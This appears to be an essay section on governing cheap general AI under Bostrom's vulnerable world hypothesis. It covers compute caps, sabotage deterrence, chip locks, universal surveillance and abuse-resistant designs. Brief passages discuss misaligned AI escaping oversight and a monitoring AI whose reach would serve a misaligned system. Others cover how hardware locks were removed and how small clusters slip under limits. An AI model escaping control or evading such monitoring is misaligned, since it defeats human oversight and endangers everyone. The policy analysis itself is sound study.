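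### Limits on training and research

States could also agree to keep general AI from becoming that cheap to train. The most detailed draft of such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. The coalition would try to halt progress before anyone built a general AI that could automate AI research.

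The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Member states would find existing AI chips through purchase records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new chips as factories produced them. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building.

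These limits work well if dangerous training takes a lot of computation. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But they would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly Byrnes's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, in about six months. Doing this without approval would be illegal, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

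A hundred RTX 4090s in one building would have 2,400 gigabytes of memory, exceeding the draft's limit of 1,280. A group could stay below the limit with 40 cards, but would then need about 11.5 months to reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP instead of 4.6. A single card would take more than three and a half years to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If one card could train a general AI within a few months, the run would not need approval.

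Scher and colleagues propose restricting research as well as chips mainly because of this problem. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. After five years, a run that needs 16 H100s today would need one-fifteenth of an H100, less than a single RTX 4090 provides. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* similarly aims to exempt consumer computers, unless dangerous AI turns out to need very little computing power.

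The coalition would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an official list, since a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

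*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) separates "controlled" research, which governments monitor, from "banned" research, which they don't allow. It suggests that states might also prohibit research that makes the agreement harder to enforce, such as work on training one model across many separate locations. In the hundred-card case, better methods of that kind would let ten people with ten cards each train a model together from home.

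The research limits seem much less likely to stop a brain-like method, because the person who discovers it might be a neuroscientist or an amateur who isn't on any government's list. Scher and colleagues would extend the limits to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but governments would have to recognize the right approach before it worked. They admit that their agreement "would not be robust" if such an approach succeeded with far less computing power.

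The agreement is therefore a way to avoid a world of cheap general AI, and would do little for people already living in one. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only under certain conditions, which might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and they think meeting them could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

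### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

States might not need a treaty if they already had good reasons to stop each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage deters every state from trying.

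The sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference, such as hacking a training run so that the resulting model performs badly. If that failed, a rival could launch an open cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be hard to protect a project from all of this. A data center above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, while an underground one takes three to five times as long to build and is still exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

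All this assumes that a dangerous project can be located and belongs to a state with something to lose. Ten thousand private builders would be too many to target, most would be working in ordinary homes, and some would not care about retaliation. A government could still threaten another government that failed to police its citizens, but the threat would be hard to carry out fairly, because even a state that tried its best would miss some builders.

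Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect deterrence to work on terrorists, so they also want to keep powerful AI away from them. They want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license naming each chip's recipient, inspectors would visit buyers, and cameras that reveal tampering would show whether the chips were still in the data center.

The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by measuring how long signals take to travel to several known places, and shut down if it is in the wrong country. It could also require a new permission code from time to time, or block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list. A location check would not affect someone who trained a model in the country where they bought the card. Limits on connections could help if training took a hundred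 cards, but not if it took one.

Such locks may not survive in private hands. In 2021, Nvidia began selling gaming cards with a limit on how fast they could mine some cryptocurrencies, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had released software that removed it. Someone who wanted to train an illegal AI would have at least as much reason to break a lock as the miners had. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to reduce, rather than eliminate, the supply of working chips that smugglers obtain, which is sensible when a dangerous project needs thousands.

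Their comparison with uranium also relies on a close link between computing power and ability. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. That correlation reflects the methods developers have used so far. A much more efficient method would break the link, because a small stock of chips could then train a strong model.

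### Watching everybody

If one graphics card is enough to train general AI and the method is public, there are no special materials or large buildings to look for, so monitors can only watch people. Bostrom describes an extreme version of this called the "High-tech Panopticon", after a prison design in which a guard could observe any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI programs analyze the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to human "freedom officers", who can speak to the wearer or send the police.

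Wearable surveillance tags monitored by AI programs could catch small training runs that electricity and sales records miss. The tags would record what people typed and what was on their screens, so encryption would not hide their work. The AI programs would still have to distinguish the training of a general AI from the other work programmers do, and a careless builder would look much like anyone else with a large computing project. They would also have to catch the builder before a misaligned system escaped, because the tags monitor only people.

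Bostrom says that if the system cost around $140 per person per year, it could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. When he published this in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates, which was roughly $88 trillion. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries (purchasing power parity), world GDP was nearer $135 trillion, and the share was about 0.8 percent.

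His statement is thus correct only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity. Market exchange rates seem more suitable for cameras and computer chips, which cost about the same everywhere, and purchasing power parity for the wages of local officers. The difference hardly matters for his argument, and it has shrunk. With 8.2 billion people and a world GDP of roughly $115 trillion at market rates, $140 each now comes to almost exactly 1 percent.

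Whether $140 would be enough matters much more. Bostrom doesn't estimate what the system would cost, and only says what would follow if the price fell that far. The answer depends largely on false alarms. Suppose an officer spends five minutes on each alarm and works 1,800 hours a year. If the AI programs wrongly flagged each person once a year, reviewing the alarms would take about 380,000 officers worldwide, which is affordable. If they flagged each person once a day, it would take about 139 million officers. Spending the whole budget on them would then provide about $8,300 per officer and leave nothing for the tags.

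Bostrom mentions a cheaper, partial version that would tag only people the authorities already considered dangerous. This might stop some malicious users, but it would miss nearly all the careless builders, who created most of the risk in the earlier example.

Every country would also have to take part. Suppose 10,000 people a year would build such an AI if nobody stopped them, and the countries where 95 percent of them live stopped all of theirs. The other 500 would continue, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the risk would be about 5 percent per year and 39 percent per decade. This is why Bostrom thinks some vulnerabilities require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Even a well-governed country would endanger everyone else if it refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy.

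### A ban imposed by one power

Bostrom says that one superpower could provide the global governance the vulnerable world hypothesis calls for, without a treaty, if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. This could be much faster than negotiating with nearly two hundred governments. But he notes that if one state already has that much power, a weak form of global governance probably exists.

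Hendrycks and colleagues think that trying to gain such power through AI would be extremely dangerous. An American project to build superintelligence in a remote desert compound would be visible from space, and they expect China would act before it succeeded, perhaps by sabotaging or attacking it. If they are right about deterrence, it would also work against any state that hopes to become dominant enough to ban dangerous AI. A state might avoid this by gaining its lead in secret, but it would then be risking everyone's safety with no outsiders able to check its work.

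Dominance would also solve only part of the problem. A dominant state could force reluctant governments to cooperate, but somebody would still have to find the graphics cards or watch the people who own them. Inspections might be enough if training took a data center, but if it took only one card, the dominant state would need something like the Panopticon in every country.

An AI system could conceivably take over that work. It might run on most of the world's computers and stop any of them from training a dangerous model, so nobody would have to wear a camera. This would be a version of the "pivotal act" that Herd doubts the first developer would attempt. It would be safe only if people had already solved alignment.

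A ban would be needed most if the training method were cheap from the beginning, but there would probably be the least time to impose one. The leading state or developer might have only months before small groups caught up.

| Remedy | One card | A hundred cards | A data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the method secret | Some delay, and then almost anyone can use it | Some delay | More useful, because a thief still needs the chips |
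| Stop selling new chips | Leaves all the cards at home | Prevents new groups from buying, but not from pooling old cards | Strong |
| Recall cards already sold | Leaves thousands of builders | Might leave only dozens of groups | Mostly unnecessary |
| Limit training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose | Runs are too small to need approval | Runs need approval, but are easy to hide | Strong if inspectors can find the chips |
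| Restrict research | Helps only before someone finds the method | Helps only before someone finds the method | Keeps training expensive for longer |
| Threaten sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose | Almost no usable targets | Few usable targets | Plausible between states, with a risk of war |
| Watch everybody | Might work if AI can recognize dangerous training | Might work, with more equipment to notice | Far more than necessary |
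| Let one power impose a ban | Also requires watching everybody | Also requires a recall or close policing | Might work with inspections |

### What has to be ready in advance

Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to wait until the danger is clear before doing any of this, and gives the Cold War as a reason. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of most of their weapons would have reduced the danger and saved a great deal of money. Yet after decades of effort, they had achieved only limited disarmament. He also mentions a more hopeful case, the Montreal Protocol, through which states successfully dealt with damage to the ozone layer. But that meant phasing out a group of industrial chemicals, which is much easier than controlling what everyone does with a computer.

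Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and, a week later, a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to act, but a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build.

Cheap AI training would probably allow a little more time than that, because a hundred gaming cards would need months for a run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. But someone who rented 1,000 H100s could finish it in about three days. So the first emergency measure should be an order to cloud companies to stop unapproved training. The companies could comply quickly if governments had already given them the rules and the legal authority. Governments would then have a few months to deal with the gaming cards in people's homes.

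Some measures would work only if they were in place before the discovery. Limits on research can't withdraw a method that has already been published. Governments can't recall graphics cards quickly if they don't know who bought them, and people have a reason to hide their cards once a ban seems likely. Locks have to be built into the hardware before it is sold, because owners could refuse to install them later.

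If every new card had a lock from today, and owners replaced 15 percent of the remaining older cards each year, about 44 percent of the older cards would still be in use after five years and 20 percent after ten. For most cards to have the lock by the time someone finds a cheap training method, manufacturers would have to start installing it long before anyone knew whether such a method existed.

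Governments could prepare other measures and hold them in reserve. The lock could stay inactive until an emergency, and sellers could keep purchase records that officials could open only under a special law. States could agree on a treaty that would take effect when researchers first demonstrated a dangerous ability on a small amount of hardware. The draft by Scher and colleagues already lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately in response to sudden changes. The new limits would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved them.

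Bostrom suggests that a government could keep even the surveillance system on standby, with the cameras and computers in place but mostly unused. That would shorten the response from years to days. But whoever controlled the system could also switch it on for other reasons, so the danger of tyranny would begin when the government built it, even if the emergency never came.

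## Weighing surveillance and central control against the danger

A government that can stop almost anyone from training a dangerous AI can also stop almost anyone from organizing an opposition party. Universal surveillance or a dominant world power might therefore prevent one disaster but cause another. Bostrom doesn't say which danger is greater.

### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom says the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone whose estimate of that probability rises from 10 to 20 percent should give the reason about twice as much weight, but may still oppose surveillance.

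The reason for surveillance and central control is also narrow, since it supports only the ability to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority strongly rejects, and to settle disputes between states when failure would devastate civilization. A government could not use it to justify reading everyone's messages to catch tax evaders.

Careless AI builders fit this description badly. Few people object to a neighbor who trains a neural network, though nearly everyone would object to one who released a plague. To stop careless builders, the police would have to suppress an activity that many people consider harmless, at least until an accident happened.

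Bostrom names several risks of surveillance and central control. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, because people with unpopular beliefs or ways of life could no longer stay anonymous. People who think everything they do is recorded might become bland and guarded. A world government might be remote from the people it ruled and slow to correct its mistakes. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, no rival state would be left to show people a better way to live.

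Bostrom calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Julian Sanchez, who warns that cameras in people's homes would be hard to dismantle even if officials needed a warrant to switch them on and obeyed that rule for years.

Bostrom also mentions that states without universal monitoring might try a harsher measure, imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that in the world of the easy bomb, people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter once a few great cities lay in ruins. With 8,200 plotters, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners. The policy would still miss the careless builders in our earlier example, who each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. A government that lowered its threshold enough to include them would jail 9,999 harmless people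 for every dangerous one.

Bostrom also lists benefits unrelated to black balls. Surveillance could nearly eliminate many crimes and allow milder punishments, and global governance could prevent ordinary wars. These benefits might be large, but they do not reduce the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance.

### Objections to the hypothesis and the remedy

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects to Bostrom's decision to say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because people already know them well. Hanson argues that anyone who looks for new reasons to want more government should look equally hard for new reasons to want less. Bostrom could answer that he wanted only to add a neglected consideration. That is a fair defense of the paper, but it doesn't justify basing a policy on the paper alone.

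Hanson also says he has never seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He cites Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on a lethality index and found that, per dollar, nuclear weapons are about as deadly as AK-47 rifles. The heavier weapons also need large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

This is good evidence that past inventions did not greatly empower lone attackers, but weaker evidence about the next invention, because a single exception would make the hypothesis true. Records of explosions up to 1932 would not have predicted the atomic bomb. One of Hanson's readers adds that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build. Likewise, someone who steals or downloads a general AI's weights pays nothing for the training.

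Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme but unlikely scenarios can support more government or less, and he doubts that people can weigh them against each other. He would rather improve governance in general, so that people could gain its advantages with fewer of its drawbacks. Weighing such scenarios is hard, but a decision to do nothing requires it just as much.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, proposes faster technological progress instead of surveillance. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing several balls at once helps. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw two at a time, the two come out together 11 percent of the time, and the black ball comes out first 44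 percent of the time. Faster drawing also shortens the wait when the antidote comes after the black ball.

This argument is weak because discovering an antidote does not put it into use. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that a dangerous technology may need to be used only once, in one place, while protection may have to work everywhere all the time. The author replies that an antidote counts only if it is powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. That fixes the definition but makes it much less likely that every black ball has an antidote.

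The essay's second argument is that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk, because states have come closer than anyone else to devastating civilization. By its figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. By its guess, at least 15 percent of the world's population would strongly resist a state as intrusive as the one Bostrom describes. Killing them all would be enough to meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

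Such a state would also have reasons to seek dangerous technology, since it would want weapons that no rebel could match. It might block useful inventions because economic growth creates new groups that demand power. And even a state that could prevent disasters might not bother, just as governments today subsidize farming that harms the environment because farmers lobby for it.

Commenters reply that Bostrom analyzes surveillance more than he recommends it. The author answers by quoting Bostrom's summary, where he writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to deal with such black balls. Both have a point, because Bostrom is describing what a general defense would require, and he leaves open whether its benefits would justify its harms. Another reply is that the strong measures could be temporary and cover only certain activities. The author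 accepts that moderate international oversight of the riskiest technologies might do some good.

Surveillance might also protect against the wrong danger. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that civilization could collapse without drawing a black ball, because each useful technology makes it depend on more things that can fail. If a system needs all of its 100 parts, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing in a year, the system has about a 9.5 percent chance of failing that year.

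Backups help a lot if they fail independently. If each of the 100 parts had an equally reliable backup, the risk would fall to about 0.01 percent. But backups often share a hidden weakness. Carmakers had several suppliers of metallic paint and learned only after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that all of them bought pigment from the same factory.

Manheim considers his hypothesis compatible with Bostrom's. He agrees that global governance might help, but says that preventive policing would not, because a collapse doesn't require anyone to intend it. He wants more investment in technologies that make systems resilient. He assumes that people will keep choosing efficiency over resilience and overlooking the weak points, and he admits that either could change. If he is right, worldwide monitoring also has the drawback that a civilization relying on it to survive would be in danger whenever a software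 fault or a war shut it down.

### When few people control general AI

Someone who wants to seize power today needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot requires 100 people and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 percent. If obedient AI systems did most of the work, so that the plot needed only five people, that chance would rise to 77 percent.

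AI could also help a ruler keep power. In a note, Bostrom imagines leaders who would kill much of their own population if it benefited them. Today this would usually cause revolts and ruin the economy, but a centralized AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. He adds that such rulers would have less reason to kill, because the AI police would already keep them safe and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a good standard of living. This eases the worry about mass murder but not about the loss of freedom, since the same police could keep the regime in power indefinitely.

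Limiting general AI to a few organizations therefore reduces the danger from careless builders but increases the danger from powerful ones. The size of each effect depends on how many builders remain. In our earlier example, cutting the number of builders from 10,000 to ten reduces the risk of an accident over a decade from nearly 100 percent to about 1 percent. Going from ten builders to one reduces that risk by only another 0.9 percentage points, and it removes every rival that could resist a seizure of power.

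This favors keeping several independent developers, unless competition makes them reckless. If racing made each of the ten developers ten times as dangerous, their combined risk over a decade would be about 9.5 percent. A single developer without competition would then be much less likely to cause an accident, and the choice would be harder.

Giving everyone a general AI would not reliably prevent a seizure of power either, because a government could run hundreds of thousands of assistants while a citizen with one graphics card could run only one. Nielsen worries that technical solutions in general move power toward the people who understand and build technology. He suspects that superintelligent AI would widen the gap between them and everyone else, even though it could help anyone do technical work.

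The AI that does the monitoring could also be dangerous. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that the Panopticon would let an AI system see nearly everything people do and send armed police after them. Both powers would be very useful to a misaligned system. A program that only sorted recordings would be less dangerous than a general AI, but it might not recognize a dangerous training run.

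### A break-even test

A simple inequality shows what the disagreement is about. Let *v* be the chance of devastation without the surveillance system, *e* the share of that risk the system prevents, *t* the chance of lasting tyranny that it adds, and *k* how bad such tyranny is compared with devastation. If we ignore the system's other costs and benefits, it is worth having when

*v* × *e* > *t* × *k*

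Suppose *v* is 20 percent, *e* is one half and *t* is 5 percent. The system then lowers the risk of devastation by 10 percentage points. If tyranny is as bad as devastation (*k* = 1), the added risk of tyranny counts as 5 points, and the system passes. If tyranny is three times as bad, the added risk counts as 15 points, and the system fails. The break-even value is *k* = 2.

With *e* still at one half, the highest value of *k* at which the system breaks even depends heavily on the other two numbers:

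| Chance of devastation without the system (*v*) | Added chance of tyranny of 1% | Of 5% | Of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 8 | 2 |

Nobody knows any of the four inputs. The value of *v* depends on whether general AI can be cheap and how much damage one AI system could do. It should also include only the risk that remains after governments have tried milder measures. If better defenses and a recall of graphics cards had already reduced *v* from 20 to 8 percent, the surveillance system would prevent only 4 percentage points of risk, and it would fail even at *k* = 1.

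The value of *e* depends on whether monitors can tell dangerous training from ordinary computing and whether every country takes part. It could be negative if the state running the system built more dangerous weapons than it stopped.

There has never been a worldwide surveillance state, so we have no track record from which to estimate *t*, and *t* grows the longer the system lasts. If the system had a 1 percent chance per year of turning into a lasting tyranny, *t* would be about 10 percent after a decade and 63 percent after a century. A temporary system would therefore be much safer, if the people in charge actually gave it up.

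Bostrom argues that *t* might be smaller than it looks, because a careful project begun in calm times could replace a worse one begun in a panic. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a crisis in which governments hastily build a surveillance system, and a 40 percent chance that the hasty system leads to tyranny. The risk of tyranny is then already 8 percent. A careful system that carried a 5 percent risk and made the hasty one unnecessary would reduce the total by 3 percentage points. But this works only if the careful system is safer and a crisis would not corrupt it.

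The last input, *k*, is partly a moral judgment, and it depends most on how long tyranny lasts. Suppose devastation kills 1.23 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of about 49 billion years of life. Suppose tyranny makes every year of life a tenth worse for 8.2 billion people, a loss equivalent to 0.82 billion years of life annually. Tyranny would then do as much harm as devastation after 60 years and three times as much after 180. A harsher regime would do this much harm sooner. If the disaster were human extinction instead, *k* would be far smaller.

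An intrusive state need not be a tyranny. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, treats existential risk as an important and hard-to-answer argument against libertarianism. Despite his title, he says that it supports "a pretty intrusive state", but not one that runs concentration camps or forbids criticism of the government. If a state could watch people closely and still let them vote it out, *t* might be small even though privacy suffered. That depends on whether anyone can design a system in which voters keep that power.

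### Designs meant to prevent abuse

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system works only if several independent parties give permission. Each official would see only the information they legitimately need, with names and other details removed where possible. Cryptography could enforce some of these rules, so citizens would not have to rely entirely on officials' promises.

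Choosing how many parties must agree is difficult because requiring more of them makes abuse less likely but makes it more likely that a needed response is blocked. Suppose five bodies hold keys to the system and each has a 20 percent chance of falling under the control of would-be tyrants. If all five must agree, the tyrants need every key, and the chance that they get them all is 0.03 percent. But if each honest body has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one blocks the response. If any three keys are enough, the chance of a blocked response falls to about 0.1 percent, but the chance of abuse rises to about 6 percent.

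These figures assume that the bodies fail independently. But a single party seizing power might take over the legislature, the courts and the police together, and then five keys would protect people little better than one.

Bostrom also suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the monitoring. When the AI flags something, the system would send the anonymized recording to 100 random people, and pass it to the authorities if at least ten of them found it suspicious. If each viewer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, about 3 percent of recordings of innocent people would go to the authorities. If that chance is 10 percent, about 55 percent would, so a prejudice held by only a tenth of the population could send the police to many innocent people. Removing names would not prevent this, because viewers could still see religious clothing or hear an accent.

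The workload could also be impossible, because 100 people would have to view each false alarm instead of one officer. If each viewing took five minutes, one false alarm per person per year would take up about eight hours of everyone's time a year, and one per day would take up more than eight hours a day.

Bostrom admits he does not know how likely such designs are to succeed in practice. People might subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, or discover its flaws only after years of normal use. Even if a system worked perfectly, other governments might copy its surveillance without its safeguards.

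Nielsen proposes a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where they apply and real-world safeguards elsewhere. He prefers this to aiming only for provably safe AI, which he thinks would help only if good people built all the superintelligent systems.

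He is encouraged by how little harm some existing surveillance seems to have done. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet serious abuse appears to be rare. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and often faced no effective competition. Designers could change all three, so he thinks surveillance could easily be improved.

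The comparison with Apple is less reassuring than it seems, because Apple is subject to courts it does not control and its customers can buy another phone. A worldwide system that people could not refuse would give them no alternative, and it might not be subject to independent courts. Nielsen also says that surveillance tends toward monopoly more naturally than computing does, which makes it a better tool for prevention but makes competition hard to arrange. If two rival agencies both watched everyone, each could expose the other's abuses, but twice as many people would have the power to commit them. He leaves the design to future work.
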